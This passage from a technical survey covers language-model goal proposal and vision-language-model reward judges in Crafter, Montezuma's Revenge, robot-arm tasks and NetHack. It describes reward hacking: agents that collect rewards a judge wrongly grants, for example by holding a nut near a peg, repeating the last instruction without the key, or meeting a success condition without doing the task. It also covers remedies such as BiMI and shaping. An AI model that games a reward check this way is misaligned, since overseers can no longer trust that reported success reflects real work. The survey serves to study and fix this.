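The priorities were the most valuable part. After 10 million steps on Craftax-Classic, SGRL scored 43.9 percent with them and 35.3 percent without. The full system gave distant goals a small weight early on, while the version without priorities did not set "collect diamond" as a goal until after 9 million steps. Qi and colleagues suspect that this early weight on distant goals explains much of the advantage. Under ELLM's classification, proposing such goals so early would count as a context-insensitive mistake.

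SGRL also uses goals to restrict what the agent can do. DeepSeek-V3 lists the actions relevant to each goal, and the agent may choose only actions listed for at least one current goal. For "make stone pickaxe", the list contains the four movement actions and the action for making that pickaxe.

A wrong goal can therefore do harm even though it carries no reward. Suppose an agent with no stone has the goals of making a stone pickaxe, making a stone sword and placing a furnace. None of these goals would allow the general interaction action, so the agent could not mine the stone that all three require.

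To limit this danger, Qi and colleagues allow each forbidden action anyway with probability ξ, which changes over the run:

- ξ = ½(1 + cos(πt / 0.4)) for t below 0.4
- ξ = ½(1 − cos(π(t − 0.4) / 0.4)) for t from 0.4 to 0.8
- ξ = 1 for t above 0.8

Here t is the fraction of training completed. The agent starts with every action available, faces the full restriction at 40 percent of training and has no restriction again from 80 percent. Agents restricted throughout training did about as well as the full system after 5 million steps (34.2 percent against 33.8 percent). After 10 million steps they reached 38.5 percent, below both the full system and the 40.0 percent of agents that were never restricted.

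### The comparison with ELLM and AdaRefiner

Qi and colleagues reran both older methods with DeepSeek-V3 in place of the original models. These are the results after 5 million steps on Craftax-Classic:

| Method | Score | Reward per episode | Steps per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 24.8% | 11.9 | 13,530 |
| ELLM, rerun | 28.4% | 12.2 | 90 |
| AdaRefiner, rerun | 28.5% | 12.3 | 30 |
| SGRL | 33.8% | 13.0 | 1,850 |

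SGRL agents first collected a diamond after about 3.7 million steps, and none of the others did so within 5 million.

The reruns put the older methods at a disadvantage. To save time and money, the team queried DeepSeek-V3 only every 200 steps, whereas the original ELLM requested goals at every step. Episodes the team recorded for a later project averaged about 320 observations, so if episodes in the reruns were similar, a typical one had only one or two sets of suggestions.

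The rerun agents also earned about twice as many achievements per episode as the original ELLM agents, which earned six without access to the game's reward. The rerun agents probably had that access, so the newer model is only one of several possible reasons for the improvement.

At these speeds, 5 million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes, ELLM 15 hours and AdaRefiner 46 hours. PPO could run about 37 million steps in SGRL's 45 minutes. Matthews and colleagues' PPO agents came close to the maximum reward on the same game in about that time, though with different settings. SGRL has an advantage when steps are scarce, as they would be for a physical robot, but that advantage may disappear in a simulator this fast.

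### Learning when a goal is premature or obsolete

*Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces SGRL's program with a model trained to propose goals for Craftax-Classic. The model is fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that reads images as well as text. Again, only the game's own reward counts.

The training data came from SGRL. The team ran agents for 90 million steps, guided by programs written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.7. For 30 million of those steps, the agents started with an iron pickaxe, because agents rarely reach diamonds on their own. The runs that started with a pickaxe supplied only 360 of the 27,715 recorded trajectories but 77 percent of the observations with a diamond. A filter then favoured informative moments, such as a change of goal or an urgent need for food, and penalised goals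 that had appeared recently.

The result was 2 million pairs of answers covering 43 goals. In each pair, the preferred answer is the list of goals that the program gave at that moment. The rejected answer is a plausible list that fits the moment less well. Some rejected lists come from a few steps later in the same episode, so their goals are premature, and some come from a few steps earlier, so their goals are obsolete. Others mix in goals from nearby steps, change the priorities or come from elsewhere in the episode.

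If an agent has just placed a table and still holds one piece of wood, "make wood pickaxe" would be the preferred goal, "collect stone" would be premature and "place table" would be obsolete.

Nobody checked that the preferred answers were better. The model learns to match SGRL's programs, including any mistakes in them. A goal from a few steps later might also be harmless, or even useful as an early hint.

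Training began with plain imitation of the preferred answers. The team then built on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. For a situation x, a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, the loss is −log σ(ΔM), where

ΔM = β [ log(π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)) − log(π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)) ].

π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and σ converts any number into a probability. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of c while halving that of r, ΔM is log 4 and σ(ΔM) is 0.8, so the model's implied probability that c is the better answer has risen from 50 to 80 percent.

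Qi and colleagues' version, KLTDPO, subtracts from ΔM a term that compares how far the model's word-by-word predictions have drifted from π₀ on the two answers. It also gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, since many of the pairs are easy.

| Source of goals | Score after 5 million steps | Reward per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 26.7% | 11.8 |
| Imitation only | 32.1% | 13.0 |
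| Imitation, then DPO | 31.9% | 13.1 |
| Imitation, then KLTDPO | 34.9% | 14.0 |
| SGRL, program by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30.6% | 12.8 |
| SGRL, program by DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8% | 13.0 |

Imitation brought most of the improvement. After ordinary DPO, the model could distinguish preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly, but the agents did no better than with imitation alone. So learning to recognise a premature goal in a prepared pair evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will propose better goals.

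KLTDPO clearly beats the older methods and plain PPO on this measure, but the evidence that it improves on its teacher is weak. Its lead of 1.1 points over SGRL is smaller than the spread between SGRL's own runs, and the comparison omits SGRL with Claude Opus 4.7's program, which supplied part of the training data. The 5 million steps also exclude the 90 million that the team played to collect the data.

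### Small rewards on top of the game's own

Other systems give the agent extra reward for completing goals. The planner in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, called SGA-ACR, proposes three subgoals at a time. The agent receives a reward of 0.2 the first time it completes each one, compared with 1 for a new achievement in the game. The language model writes a new plan every 100 steps, or sooner if the agent finishes the old one. Each new plan can reward the same subgoal again, so an agent that repeats an easy subgoal across five plans receives as much reward as it would for one new achievement.

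Knowledge of the game mattered more than this bonus. Removing the bonus lowered the score after a million steps by 1.5 points. Removing the information the planner had drawn from Hafner's paper and the game's code lowered it by 4.5 points, to 13.1 percent.

*Causal-aware Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a much looser bonus. It adds the cosine similarity between the goal text and the agent's observation text to the game's reward. This measures whether the surroundings resemble the goal, not whether the agent acted on it. With the goal "obtain wood", an agent might collect the bonus at every step by standing among trees.

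Their method for checking prerequisites is more careful. A language model, Llama 3 8B, suggests causal links, such as trees leading to wood or, wrongly, to stone. To test the link between trees and wood, a program sets up a separate copy of the game with trees around the agent, has the agent chop one and checks whether its wood has increased. This works only for actions the agent has already learned, so the links that matter most for later tools are tested last.

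Chen and colleagues' agents scored 18.9 percent after a million steps. Without the tests, they scored 14.7 percent, slightly below the 15.6 percent that PPO scored with no language model, so untested links did not help. The gain may depend heavily on the model and the setup, since the same method scored only 13.2 percent with Qwen3-8B in the SGA-ACR experiments.

### DLLM: rewards for imagined achievements

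DLLM (Liu et al., 2024) rewards the agent for goals it reaches in imagined play. It builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game, called a world model, and trains the policy on imagined play. DLLM also trains the world model to predict an embedding of a description of each step, such as "collect wood".

1. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 suggests five goals.
2. Starting from a recorded moment of play, the world model imagines the next 15 steps.
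3. If the predicted description of an imagined step has a similarity above 0.5 to one of the goals, the agent earns a bonus. Each goal can pay only once per imagined sequence.
4. The policy learns from the sum of the bonus and the game's reward, as predicted by the world model.

The bonus is α × w × i, where w is the similarity, i is the goal's novelty and α, normally 1, sets the scale. Random network distillation measures novelty, so the bonus shrinks as a goal becomes familiar. The formula also subtracts the average novelty, which as written makes the bonus negative for goals more familiar than usual.

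Imagined successes can be false. A world model with little training might predict that an agent with bare hands will collect stone, but when the agent tries this in the real game, the world model learns from the failure. ELLM's check has no such correction. Errors in the captions are harder to remove because the world model learns to predict the captions whether or not they are true.

DLLM scored 26.4 percent after a million steps with GPT-4, compared with 14.5 percent for DreamerV3 alone. Its score of 38.1 percent after 5 million steps is higher than the later results of SGRL and the tuned planner, though those systems were tested in Craftax-Classic and used a simpler learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues list no DreamerV3 result at 5 million steps, so it is unclear how much of the 38.1 percent is due to the goals.

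Halving α, which sets the size of the bonus, reduced performance slightly, while doubling it reduced performance drastically. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents with too large a bonus pursue it at the expense of the game's reward. Keeping the bonus for each goal constant made agents slightly better early in training but much worse later.

With a well-chosen bonus, agents tolerated many bad suggestions, as the earlier count of GPT-4's goals in Crafter showed. A further test used HomeGrid, a simulated home where a robot follows instructions and the correct goals for each situation can be identified. GPT-4's goals were correct 53 percent of the time when it was given only what the robot could see, and 67 percent when it was told where everything was. Agents given the more accurate set of goals did about as well as agents whose goals were always correct.

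### What better goals cost

| System | Language-model calls during training | Extra play or data | Knowledge of the game in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaRefiner | Two models every 20 steps | None | List of actions |
| SGRL | One every 2 million steps, plus one for each new goal | None | Recipes, required tools and achievements |
| Preference-tuned planner | Its own 8-billion-parameter model, potentially at every step | 90 million steps of play, reduced to 2 million pairs | None directly, but SGRL's programs supplied the answers |
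| SGA-ACR | Two or three at least every 100 steps | None | Facts drawn from Hafner's paper and the game's code |
| DLLM | One every 10 steps, with stored replies | About 1,000 captioned steps from another trained agent | A few example goals |

SGRL takes little effort to run because people had already written down the rules of Crafter. The tuned planner no longer needs those rules in its prompt, but it learned from programs that relied on them. For a new game without a manual, a team would first have to obtain the recipes or find another source of good examples. AdaRefiner and DLLM could start with much less if someone can describe the game's state in words. For DLLM, that includes captions for training its captioner, which Liu and colleagues generated by modifying the simulator.

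## When a vision-language model judges success

Most of the success checks described so far read the game's internal state, either directly or through captions that a program writes from it. A robot in a kitchen has no such state to read, only camera images. A vision-language model (VLM) can be used to check those images against a goal such as "put the lid on the pot" and determine whether the agent should be rewarded, so nobody has to write a condition for each goal. However, the agent may learn to produce outcomes that the model wrongly classifies as success.

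*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested rewards from a vision-language model (VLM) in three games: Crafter, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and a task in the grid world Minigrid where the agent must touch objects in a set order. In all three, agents with VLM rewards did worse than agents with a novelty bonus, and no better than agents with neither.

### How similarity rewards the wrong trajectory

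Each agent in these experiments follows a fixed list of instructions, such as "climb down the middle ladder". The judge uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give an image and a matching text similar embeddings. At each step, the program computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current instruction and the agent's play, and adds it to the game's reward. One version of the judge uses several recent frames, and the other uses only the latest. When the rewards for an instruction add up to 2, the program moves on to the next one.

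An agent can therefore get through an instruction without carrying it out. If standing near the ladder hypothetically gave a similarity of 0.4, five steps there would be enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents collected reward across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. They also favoured the actions that were easiest to repeat, such as walking in the direction the instruction mentioned, over jumps that needed good timing.

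Huang and colleagues trace such errors to two weaknesses of similarity scores. One is that phrases that share most of their words can have close embeddings even when their outcomes would be very different, as with "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill." ELLM's check confused chopping trees with chopping grass in the same way.

The other weakness is that the score largely ignores how the parts of a task fit together, because an embedding reflects what appears in a sentence or clip much better than the order of events. For the instruction "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance", a clip of someone doing the steps in the wrong order can still score well because it contains the same actions and objects. So can a clip that ends after someone picks up a tool but before they fix the machine. A judge given only the latest frame cannot check the order.

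### Tests with altered clips and instructions

To measure these weaknesses, the team took clips that matched their instructions and altered either the clip or the instruction. They played the frames backwards or changed "do" to "do not do". They also joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or the instructions, or removed one clip or one instruction. The clips no longer matched the instructions and should have scored low, but the judges still gave them high scores in all three games.

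The judges had even trained on similar altered pairs as examples to reject. The team had fine-tuned them on about 80,000 matched examples each for Crafter and Minigrid, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. More of this training might help, but these results suggest that adding counterexamples is not enough to solve the problem.

The judge's accuracy on ordinary test clips was a poor guide to how well it would work in training. The team reports a precision of 98 percent for the multi-frame judge in Crafter, meaning that 98 percent of the clips it accepted were real successes. (Its reported recall and F1 score imply a precision of only about 76 percent, unless the team averaged the figures in different ways.) Agents trained with that judge scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without it. The test clips came from experts, but an agent that is just starting to learn spends most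 of its time doing things no expert would do.

### Why most rewards for a rare goal can be wrong

As with LMA3's judge, precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an agent reaches a goal in 2 percent of its episodes. The judge recognises 90 percent of the successes and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the failures. In 1,000 episodes:

- The agent succeeds 20 times, and the judge rewards 18 of these successes.
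- It fails 980 times, and the judge rewards 49 of these failures.

Of the 67 rewards, only 18, or about 27 percent, are deserved. In general, if p is the agent's success rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of deserved rewards is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If an agent succeeded in half of its episodes, about 95 percent of the same judge's success verdicts would be correct, so a test set with many successes is a poor guide to how a judge will perform early in training. For the beginner, cutting false alarms matters far more than catching the last few successes. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent would increase the share of correct success verdicts from 27 to 29 percent, while cutting false alarms from 5 to 0.5 percent would increase it to 79 percent.

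The calculation uses a fixed false-alarm rate, but the rate changes as the agent learns. If the 5 percent of failures that earn a reward all involve holding an object near its target, the agent can learn to do that every time. Practice can also make real successes more common, so that they earn a larger share of the rewards. The outcome depends on which behaviour the agent can find and repeat more easily. In the long run, the judge's average error rate matters less than whether some wrong behaviour reliably earns a reward.

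### False positives and false negatives in Montezuma's Revenge

Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with simulated judges that read the agent's position from the game, to separate the effects of the two kinds of error from CLIP's other problems. The agent needed a key to leave through a particular door, which was its task. An exact judge rewarded the agent for reaching the right place for each instruction, in the right order. One faulty judge also gave small rewards for getting within a certain distance of the target, and the other ignored the order of the instructions.

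| Rewards added to the game's own | Reached the exit | Speed of learning (area under the reward curve) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | – |
| Exact instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty (RND) | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and exact instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty and rewards for coming close | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty and rewards in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

Agents that were rewarded for following the instructions in any order kept repeating the last one, "walk left to the door", without the key. Every reward was for a place the agent had really reached, and carrying out the whole list would still have earned the most. But the nearby reward was so much easier to get that even the novelty bonus seldom drew the agents away. With the other faulty judge, the agents visited dead ends more often, because an agent falling off a cliff can pass close to a target.

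The team treats the novelty-only agents as having a judge that misses every success. These agents always reached the exit, so missing every success did less harm than either kind of false reward. That conclusion depends on the novelty bonus, which gives the agents another reason to explore. Without it, agents that received no instruction rewards never reached the exit, while those with exact rewards always did.

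Another experiment compared missed rewards with false ones at increasing error rates. One simulated judge failed to reward a given percentage of the targets, and another gave a single small reward of 0.1 at each of the wrong places covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards did more damage, but the percentages are hard to compare, because 10 percent of a map contains many more places than 10 percent of a short list of targets.

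Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the difference. They treat the judge's score as an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect. If the estimate is never too high, there is a limit on how far it can mislead the agent. If it is too high somewhere, the agent may go there more often and meet further overestimates, which can compound the error. They acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm of false positives, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore.

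### BiMI: fewer and smaller rewards

The team's remedy, called BiMI (binary mutual information), changes how the program turns similarity scores into rewards. The judge itself stays the same.

1. The researchers collect clips that really do match their instructions, and set a threshold q that about 90 percent of them should pass.
2. During play, the program pays nothing for an instruction until a similarity score reaches q. It then pays once and moves on to the next instruction.
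3. From the previous round of training, the program calculates how often each instruction passed the threshold, as a share of all steps. It subtracts this share from the reward.

For an instruction k, the reward at the moment of acceptance is

r = max(1 − pₖ, 0),

where pₖ is the share from the third step. If the judge thinks it sees the agent climbing a ladder at 60 percent of all steps, the reward for that instruction falls to 0.4. An instruction that passes at 1 percent of steps still pays 0.99.

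Rewarding the agent only once prevents it from collecting many small rewards for standing in a promising place. The subtraction reduces rewards for instructions that the judge accepts suspiciously often. The threshold guarantees that the judge detects most real successes, but does not limit how many failures also pass. A false positive also moves the agent on to the next instruction before it has finished the current one.

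These are the results with the multi-frame judge, using Hafner's formula for the score in each game:

| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| VLM similarity | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, BiMI did much better than the original similarity rewards, but a novelty bonus alone did almost as well as BiMI and the bonus together. The strongest evidence for BiMI comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination clearly beat either one alone. Even there, the agents remained far from solving the game, but they trained for only 8 million frames, and mastering it takes about a billion.

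In Crafter, every version with instruction rewards did worse than plain PPO. Part of the reason is that the subtraction lowers the reward for frequent successes as well as frequent mistakes. An agent in Crafter has to drink repeatedly to survive, so BiMI reduces the reward for drinking even if the judge is right each time. The fixed list of instructions also led towards a diamond and didn't cover how to respond to a zombie attack. A better judge would not have fixed these problems, so the Crafter results are weak evidence about VLM errors.

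### One judge that worked and one that failed

Other researchers have had more success with CLIP. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained agents only on rewards from a CLIP judge. The judge's reward and the true success rate rose together. The steady gap between them showed that the judge made errors, but the team saw no reward hacking within its training budget.

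Their judge asks whether the image fits the goal better than it fits other goals that are achievable in the same environment:

P(g) = exp(s_g / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here s_g is the similarity between the image and goal g, the sum runs over all the goals in the comparison, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect P(g). The agent gets a reward of 1 if P(g) exceeds a threshold. Suppose an image of a phone screen has a similarity of 0.30 to "Gmail" and 0.29 to "Calculator". A fixed similarity threshold of 0.25 would accept both. In the comparison, neither goal gets a high probability unless τ is very small, because their similarities are so close, so the judge can withhold the reward. This guards only against mistakes where the image also resembles another goal on the list.

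The wording "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", presumably because picture captions describe what is visible and rarely give instructions. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded play more accurately and produced better agents.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite with a much newer judge, Qwen3-VL-8B. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Over five training runs, the judge's reward kept rising while true success stayed at zero.

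| | Baumli and colleagues | Gumbsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find, lift and place objects in a simulated home; open apps on a simulated phone | Fit a nut onto a peg with a simulated robot arm |
| Judge | CLIP, comparing the goal with other goals | Qwen3-VL-8B, answering 1 or 0 about one goal |
| After a reward | The episode ends | The episode continues, with a new verdict at every step |
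| Agent at the start | Untrained | Had learned from demonstrations |

The judge's error rates explain much of the failure. On clips cut from three demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B classified 5.3 percent as successes when the nut was not yet on the peg, but only 0.6 percent when it was. If these rates held during training, finishing the task would have cut the agent's reward by almost 90 percent. The judge often counted merely picking up the nut as success, and because the episode continued, the agent could collect that reward repeatedly.

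The differences between the tasks favour CLIP. An open app fills the screen, while a nut resting on a peg looks much like a nut held just above it. But some tasks in the simulated home, such as placing one object near another, were harder to judge by sight. Training length is a less convincing explanation. Baumli and colleagues might have seen a decline in a longer run, since the agent could have found a behaviour that fools their judge. But the robot arm agents never succeeded at all, so their failure was not a late decline. Nobody has varied the task, the judge and the stopping rule one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

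### A stricter threshold

A VLM that answers yes or no also assigns a probability to each answer, so researchers can require a higher probability before they accept a yes. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this while improving a real robot arm's skill at stacking blocks, opening books, erasing marks, scooping snacks and drawing circles. A learned video model generated further attempts at these tasks, and the robot's policy was trained to imitate those that a version of Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned on the robot's own attempts, classified as successful.

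When prompted for a yes or no, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures in a sample the team labelled by hand. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8 percent of real trials on average, up from 46.0 percent. A policy that imitated only its real successes, without the imaginary attempts, reached 75.2 percent. The filtered imaginary attempts were therefore useful, but this comparison does not show how much the threshold contributed.

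A strict judge suits this setting. The robot already succeeded nearly half the time, and the video model could produce 500 attempts per task in each round, so rejecting many real successes wasted little besides computing time. The policy also imitated a fixed collection of attempts, so it couldn't learn to exploit the judge's errors between updates. Rejecting real successes would do more harm to an agent that reaches a goal only once in a thousand episodes. A higher threshold also doesn't help with errors that the judge makes confidently, such as the high scores that CLIP gave to steps in the wrong order.

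### Prompts tuned on demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues instead rewrote the question they put to the judge. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs a few demonstrations with labels that show when the task is complete. A program cuts each one into clips that stop at different moments, so that a single demonstration supplies many unfinished attempts. A second VLM reads the current instruction, sees some of the clips that the judge got wrong and writes a new instruction. The program keeps the new version if it scores better on

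correct rejections + 0.01 × correct acceptances,

where both terms are rates. The tiny weight on acceptances means that avoiding false positives comes first. It also makes an instruction that rejects everything look almost perfect, so the team repeats the search ten times and keeps the best result.

| Simulated task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
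|---|---:|---:|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Place a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The last row is a test of the claim that false positives do more harm than missed successes. The tuned judge missed 93 percent of the finished clips, yet simulated robots that started from demonstrations learned the task better with it than with the original judge. The robots got one verdict at the end of each episode, when success may be easier to see than in the average finished clip.

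Because the search only has to fit three demonstrations, it can produce an odd success condition. One instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout. Two of the alternative instructions for closing a box require the box to be off the table, which is not part of the task. Agents trained with different instructions reached similar success rates, so these quirks did little harm in the same scene. The team acknowledges that they could matter if the camera position or background changed.

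For a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the team used ten demonstrations to tune the instruction. After about 100 episodes, the robot's success rate was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written check of the arm's position. This result is encouraging, though it covers one task and three training runs.

### Judges trained for the purpose

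In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained judges on about 45,000 scored videos of real robots. Most available videos show successes, so the team had to create failures. They paired videos with different commands, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot, and they cut successful videos short. CLIP failed to detect similar alterations, but the new judges are full language models that can relate the command to the video in more detail. They score the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

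On a test of 2,831 human-checked examples, the larger model, RoboReward 8B, was off by 0.67 points on average. The same model before this training was off by 0.89, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. The ranking predates the current generation of general models. The average also gives equal weight to scores that are too high and too low, though they may affect learning very differently.

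The team then trained a real robot arm with each source of reward and tested it 20 times per task:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, too, judges with smaller errors produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Judges trained to score progress also led to faster learning than judges trained to score only success or failure. This seems to conflict with the case for all-or-nothing rewards in BiMI. One difference is that RoboReward gives a single score when an episode ends, so an agent can't accumulate partial credit by waiting in a promising state.

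A model trained to judge success may not work outside the setting it was trained on. Gumbsch and colleagues used RoboReward's scores in their simulated tasks and got no consistent success, whether they used the original 1-to-5 scores, rescaled them or converted them to yes or no. They suspect that a judge trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated ones. A game like Crafter looks even less like those videos than simulated robots do.

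The evidence from physical robots covers two tasks for RoboReward, one for the tuned prompts and five for VLAW. In VLAW, the VLM judged only imagined attempts. The evidence on BiMI and on which of the two errors does more harm comes from games and simulations.

### Shaping: scores that cancel out

Researchers can limit the harm from inaccurate scores by changing how they add them to the reward, even without making the scores more accurate. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding reward through potential-based shaping does not change which policies are optimal. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies their theorem to scores from a language model.

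The language model reads a description of state s and gives a score Φ(s) between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to its goal. The agent doesn't receive this score directly. When it moves from s to s′, the program adds the following to the game's own reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when the score rises and pays when it falls. Over T steps, with later rewards discounted by γ as usual, the additions come to

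[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels (a telescoping sum). If play continues indefinitely, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every policy starting from s₀, so the policy that had the highest total reward before the scores were added still has the highest, however wrong the scores are.

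Suppose the language model wrongly scores a dead end 0.9 and the corridor outside 0.2. With direct rewards, the agent could earn 0.9 on every visit to the dead end. With shaping and γ close to 1, it gains about 0.7 on entering and loses about 0.7 on leaving, so walking in and out earns almost no net reward.

The proof needs care when an episode ends, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. Hounwanou and colleagues checked the theorem on a game with three states. When every state scored 1, the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71. If only −Φ(s₀) had remained, it would have fallen to −0.10. The γᵀΦ(s_T) term did not change the best policy in that game, but in another game it could reward an agent for ending the episode in a state with an undeservedly high score. Setting the final state's score to zero removes the term.

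A similar leftover term appears when the goal changes during an episode. The published formula scores both s and s′ against the old goal, but the next step starts from the score for the new goal. If the agent switches from goal g to goal h in state s at step t, the two scores don't cancel, and the sum contains an extra γᵗ[Φ(s, g) − Φ(s, h)]. An agent that seems to have finished g and hardly begun h gets a bonus of nearly 1 for the switch. If a faulty check triggers the switch too early, the agent may still get part of that bonus. Scoring s′ against the new goal would restore the cancellation.

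The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, and bad scores can slow learning indefinitely. Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet tested whether a language model's scores speed up learning. They ran one small training experiment, in a Minigrid room with a locked door. They left out shaping because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks. The check for completed subgoals never reported a success. It looked for phrases such as "pick up", while the language model had proposed subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". The agent therefore kept its first subgoal for the whole episode.

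Shaping does not change which policy is best under the reward it is added to. If that reward comes from the game, as in DLLM or in Montezuma's Revenge, wrong scores can't change the best policy. But if the VLM's verdict is itself the reward, as it was for the robot arm with the nut, the best policy may be to hold the nut where the VLM wrongly judges the task finished, and shaping would preserve that policy. Using the shaping term as the only reward would not help, since every policy would then earn the same total and the agent would have nothing to learn.

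## NetHack: rewards from message preferences and an exploited success condition

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that draws everything, from doors to monsters, as text characters on a grid. The player explores a new dungeon in every game, looking for an amulet at the bottom, and must start over after dying.

A language model could propose goals for NetHack, but someone would then have to supply a success check for each one. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead had a language model judge which of two game messages is the better sign of progress, and turned its answers into a reward for the messages an agent sees. This reward replaces an explicit list of goals. But one of the tasks they used to test Motif had its own success condition, and the agents learned to meet it without doing the task.

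### From preferences to reward

NetHack displays a short message on 10 to 20 percent of screens, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens." These messages serve as ready-made captions and mostly describe what happened, whereas ELLM's captions in Crafter described what the agent attempted.

Motif has three phases:

1. Llama 2, in its 70-billion-parameter version, compares 500,000 pairs of messages. For each pair it writes down what it knows about NetHack, analyses both messages and answers "1", "2" or "none". The messages come from agents that were learning to maximise the game's score.
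2. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each message a number that fits these preferences.
3. A new agent trains with PPO and receives these numbers as reward, either alone or added to a task's own reward.

If the reward model gives messages a and b the numbers r(a) and r(b), the implied probability that a is better is

P(a ≻ b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))].

The training loss for a pair is

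- −log P(a ≻ b) if the language model preferred a,
- −log P(b ≻ a) if it preferred b,
- −½ [log P(a ≻ b) + log P(b ≻ a)] if it preferred neither.

If the reward model scores "The door opens." at 2 and "It's solid stone." at 0, the predicted probability that the door message is better is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the language model also preferred the door message and 2.13 if it preferred the stone message. If the language model had no preference, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

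The agent's reward for a message m is r(m) / N(m)³, where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second "You kill the newt!" earns an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. This rule is less strict than ELLM's once-per-episode rule but just as important. Without it, agents got stuck in loops, seeking out armour and weapons they had no action to use.

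Messages in the lower half of the reward model's range earn the agent no reward. Klissarov and colleagues added this threshold to reduce noise, but it also removes the penalty for messages the language model ranked low. Kicking a kitten produces one of the lowest-ranked messages, yet the agent receives no greater penalty for it than for bumping into a wall.

### What the agents learned

Agents trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did best. The agents trained on the score hurried down the stairs and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The score rewards agents for killing their pet, and the agents trained on it did so in 99 percent of games. Those trained on Motif's reward did so in 33 percent, though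 this varied widely between runs.

One sentence in the prompt asked the language model to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Agents still did well without that sentence, but significantly worse than with it.

A high score is also weak evidence of progress. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that monsters keep appearing on the easy levels, so an agent can raise its score forever without getting closer to finishing the game. The tasks with a single distant reward are more informative. When the task was to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon, agents trained on the task's reward never succeeded, with or without an RND novelty bonus. Agents with Motif's reward made significant progress, even without the task's reward. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, RND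 did better in the end.

In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose the actions directly, but it made no progress. Language models now play NetHack themselves, and *PRO-LONG* (2026) uses the game to test whether a log of earlier play helps them.

### Finding the Oracle without leaving the first level

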